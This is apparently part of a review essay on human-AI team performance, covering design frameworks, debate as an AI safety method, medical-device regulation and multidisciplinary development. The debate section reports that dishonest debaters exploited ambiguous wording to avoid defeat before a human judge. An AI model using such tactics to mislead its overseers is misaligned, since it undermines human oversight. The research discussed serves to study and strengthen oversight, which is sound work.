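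Their design principles follow from this scheme. Designers should define the team's goals and limits, build shared stores of knowledge, and decide how the AI will direct people's attention and when people should question it. They should also divide the roles and keep training and evaluating the team.

The framework doesn't produce numerical predictions. For example, it recommends setting a confidence level below which the AI should defer to a person, but gives no way to calculate that level. The paper also states that the framework is not based on data. A designer could use it as a checklist, but not to predict which of two designs will score higher.

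Some of its empirical claims are doubtful too. Gonzalez and colleagues include classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty in the "sweet spot" for human-AI teams. These are mostly decision tasks, and in the 2024 meta-analysis teams did worse on such tasks, on average, than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. They also write that clinicians with AI outperform either alone when the clinicians have learned to question the AI and the AI supplies evidence. Judging by its title, the source they cite for this is an experiment on how patients evaluate medical consultations.

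The mix of authors does show in their references, which include Mozannar and Sontag's paper on deferral, from a machine-learning conference, and the experiment with a synthetic drone pilot, from the journal Human Factors.

Gonzalez does make numerical predictions in other work, using cognitive models that learn from a person's past choices. Bittel (2026), in *The Next Generation of AI Won’t Replace Humans*, quotes her as saying that these models start out predicting little better than chance. After a few dozen decisions in some controlled tasks, they have matched up to 95% of a person's choices.

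That is a best case, and its meaning depends on how varied the choices are. If someone picks the same option nine times in ten, a program that always predicts that option will be right 90% of the time. The models also predict what one person will choose, not how well a team will do. Still, they could supply a rule for when the person follows the AI, which is one part a predictive model of joint performance needs. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* proposes four ways to connect cognitive models with machine learning, including aligning how people and machines represent things.

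### Social scientists in AI safety

Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, both then at OpenAI, had made a similar appeal in 2019, arguing that AI safety needs social scientists. Developers train AI systems on human judgements, so the results depend on when people judge well and when bias or emotion misleads them. Irving and Askell thought that finding this out requires experiments on people.

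Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. The AI of the time couldn't argue well enough to test the method, so they proposed that people play the AI systems as well as the judge, much as a hidden person plays the AI in a Wizard of Oz study. This would let researchers run experiments on people before the technology was ready.

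OpenAI ran such debates, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could avoid defeat by exploiting ambiguous wording. The researchers changed the rules in response. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

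These experiments support Irving and Askell's claim that studying people can improve a safety method before the AI is ready. They are weaker evidence that the field needs social scientists, because computer scientists did much of the work.

### Do regulators ask for joint performance?

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, issued ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) lists the seventh as "focus is placed on the performance of the human-AI team".

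The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which these regulators belong, issued its own version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, in January 2025. The first principle calls for multidisciplinary expertise throughout the product's life. The seventh calls for assessing the performance of the human-AI team in the setting where people will use the device, "rather than just the device in isolation". The factors it lists include users' skills, their understanding of the output and the potential for over-reliance. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes the ten principles as practically identical to those of 2021.

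The principles specify no baselines and no minimum performance for the team, so a manufacturer could leave out how the device performs alone.

IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, is more detailed but not binding. For devices that support a person's decisions, it advises manufacturers to "consider" studies that explicitly assess the performance and safety of the human-AI team. It also warns that over-reliance may develop over time and that early tests may miss it. But the metrics listed in its appendix, such as accuracy and recall, all measure the model's performance. Its only example of a measure for the human-AI team is user satisfaction, which can be high even when a tool misleads its users.

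The draft also suggests that manufacturers investigate when clinicians often override a device that seems to be working as expected. It mentions "silent" tests, in which the AI processes cases during normal work but clinicians don't see its output. These tests record the clinicians' answers and the AI's on the same cases, so once the right answers are known, a researcher can calculate both solo scores and the error overlap. They can't show how clinicians respond to the AI's advice.

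Few authorised AI medical devices have strong clinical evidence behind them. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues analysed the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by early December 2025 and could link only 2.5% (about 34) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, which AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* explains as whether they improve patients' health.

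Those figures suggest that a device can reach the market without a trial showing what happens when clinicians use it on real patients. They don't show how many manufacturers measured joint performance, because a manufacturer can test how accurately radiologists read scans with its device without following any patient's health, and the analysis could miss tests that nobody registered or published. Some of the devices are also older than the principles.

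### Do multidisciplinary teams build better systems?

The National Academies committee, Xu and Gao, and Gonzalez and colleagues all recommend multidisciplinary work, but none supports the recommendation with a controlled comparison. The committee called for research to explore and evaluate ways to get such teams to collaborate. The committee's best example, the study by Singer and colleagues, covered only successful tools.

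Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied 62 scientific collaborations funded by the NSF and reported in 2005 that projects with more disciplines had as many good outcomes as those with fewer. Projects spread over more universities were less well coordinated and had fewer good outcomes, although meeting in person reduced the problem somewhat. Distance may therefore be a bigger obstacle than differences between disciplines. If so, an AI developer would do better to seat a human-factors researcher among its engineers than to hire a university department in another city.

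Interdisciplinary work can still slow researchers down. In a 2017 study of nearly 900 scientists, Erin Leahey and colleagues found that those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations. Publishing less could discourage a young researcher who needs publications quickly. In both studies the scientists chose their own projects, and neither measured whether a product worked for its users.

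AI may reduce some of these difficulties. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment at one company in which a single engineer directed AI agents that stood in for other disciplines, such as product analysis and software architecture. Questions that crossed disciplines took minutes to answer, compared with days in a conventional team. The agents also filled gaps in the engineer's skills.

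An AI agent could similarly tell a developer what human-factors researchers know about alarms or over-reliance, but it would be less help with facts nobody has written down. The same case study lists undocumented systems and a lot of unspoken knowledge among the conditions that limit the approach, and both are common where people use AI. Before Beede's team visited the Thai clinics, an agent could have suggested checking the lighting, but someone would still have had to go there to check it.

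AI can also create divisions within a team. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) suggests that members who each work privately with their own AI may find it harder to evaluate the work together, and that a team may generate material faster than its members can assess it. It proposes AI systems that connect the researchers' separate work and show where they disagree. These are hypotheses for others to test, but they give reason to doubt that giving everyone an AI is enough to bring the disciplines together.

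To test multidisciplinary teams directly, experimenters would give many development teams the same task and randomly choose which ones get a human-factors researcher from the first day. The other teams would get an extra engineer, so that the two groups differ in expertise but not in size. New users would then try each finished system, and the experimenters would score the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

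By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 64 teams in each group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups of systems. Few companies could pay for 128 versions of a medical device. With a modular testbed, however, each team would build only one part, such as the display or the rule for when the AI defers, and student teams could do that in a single course.
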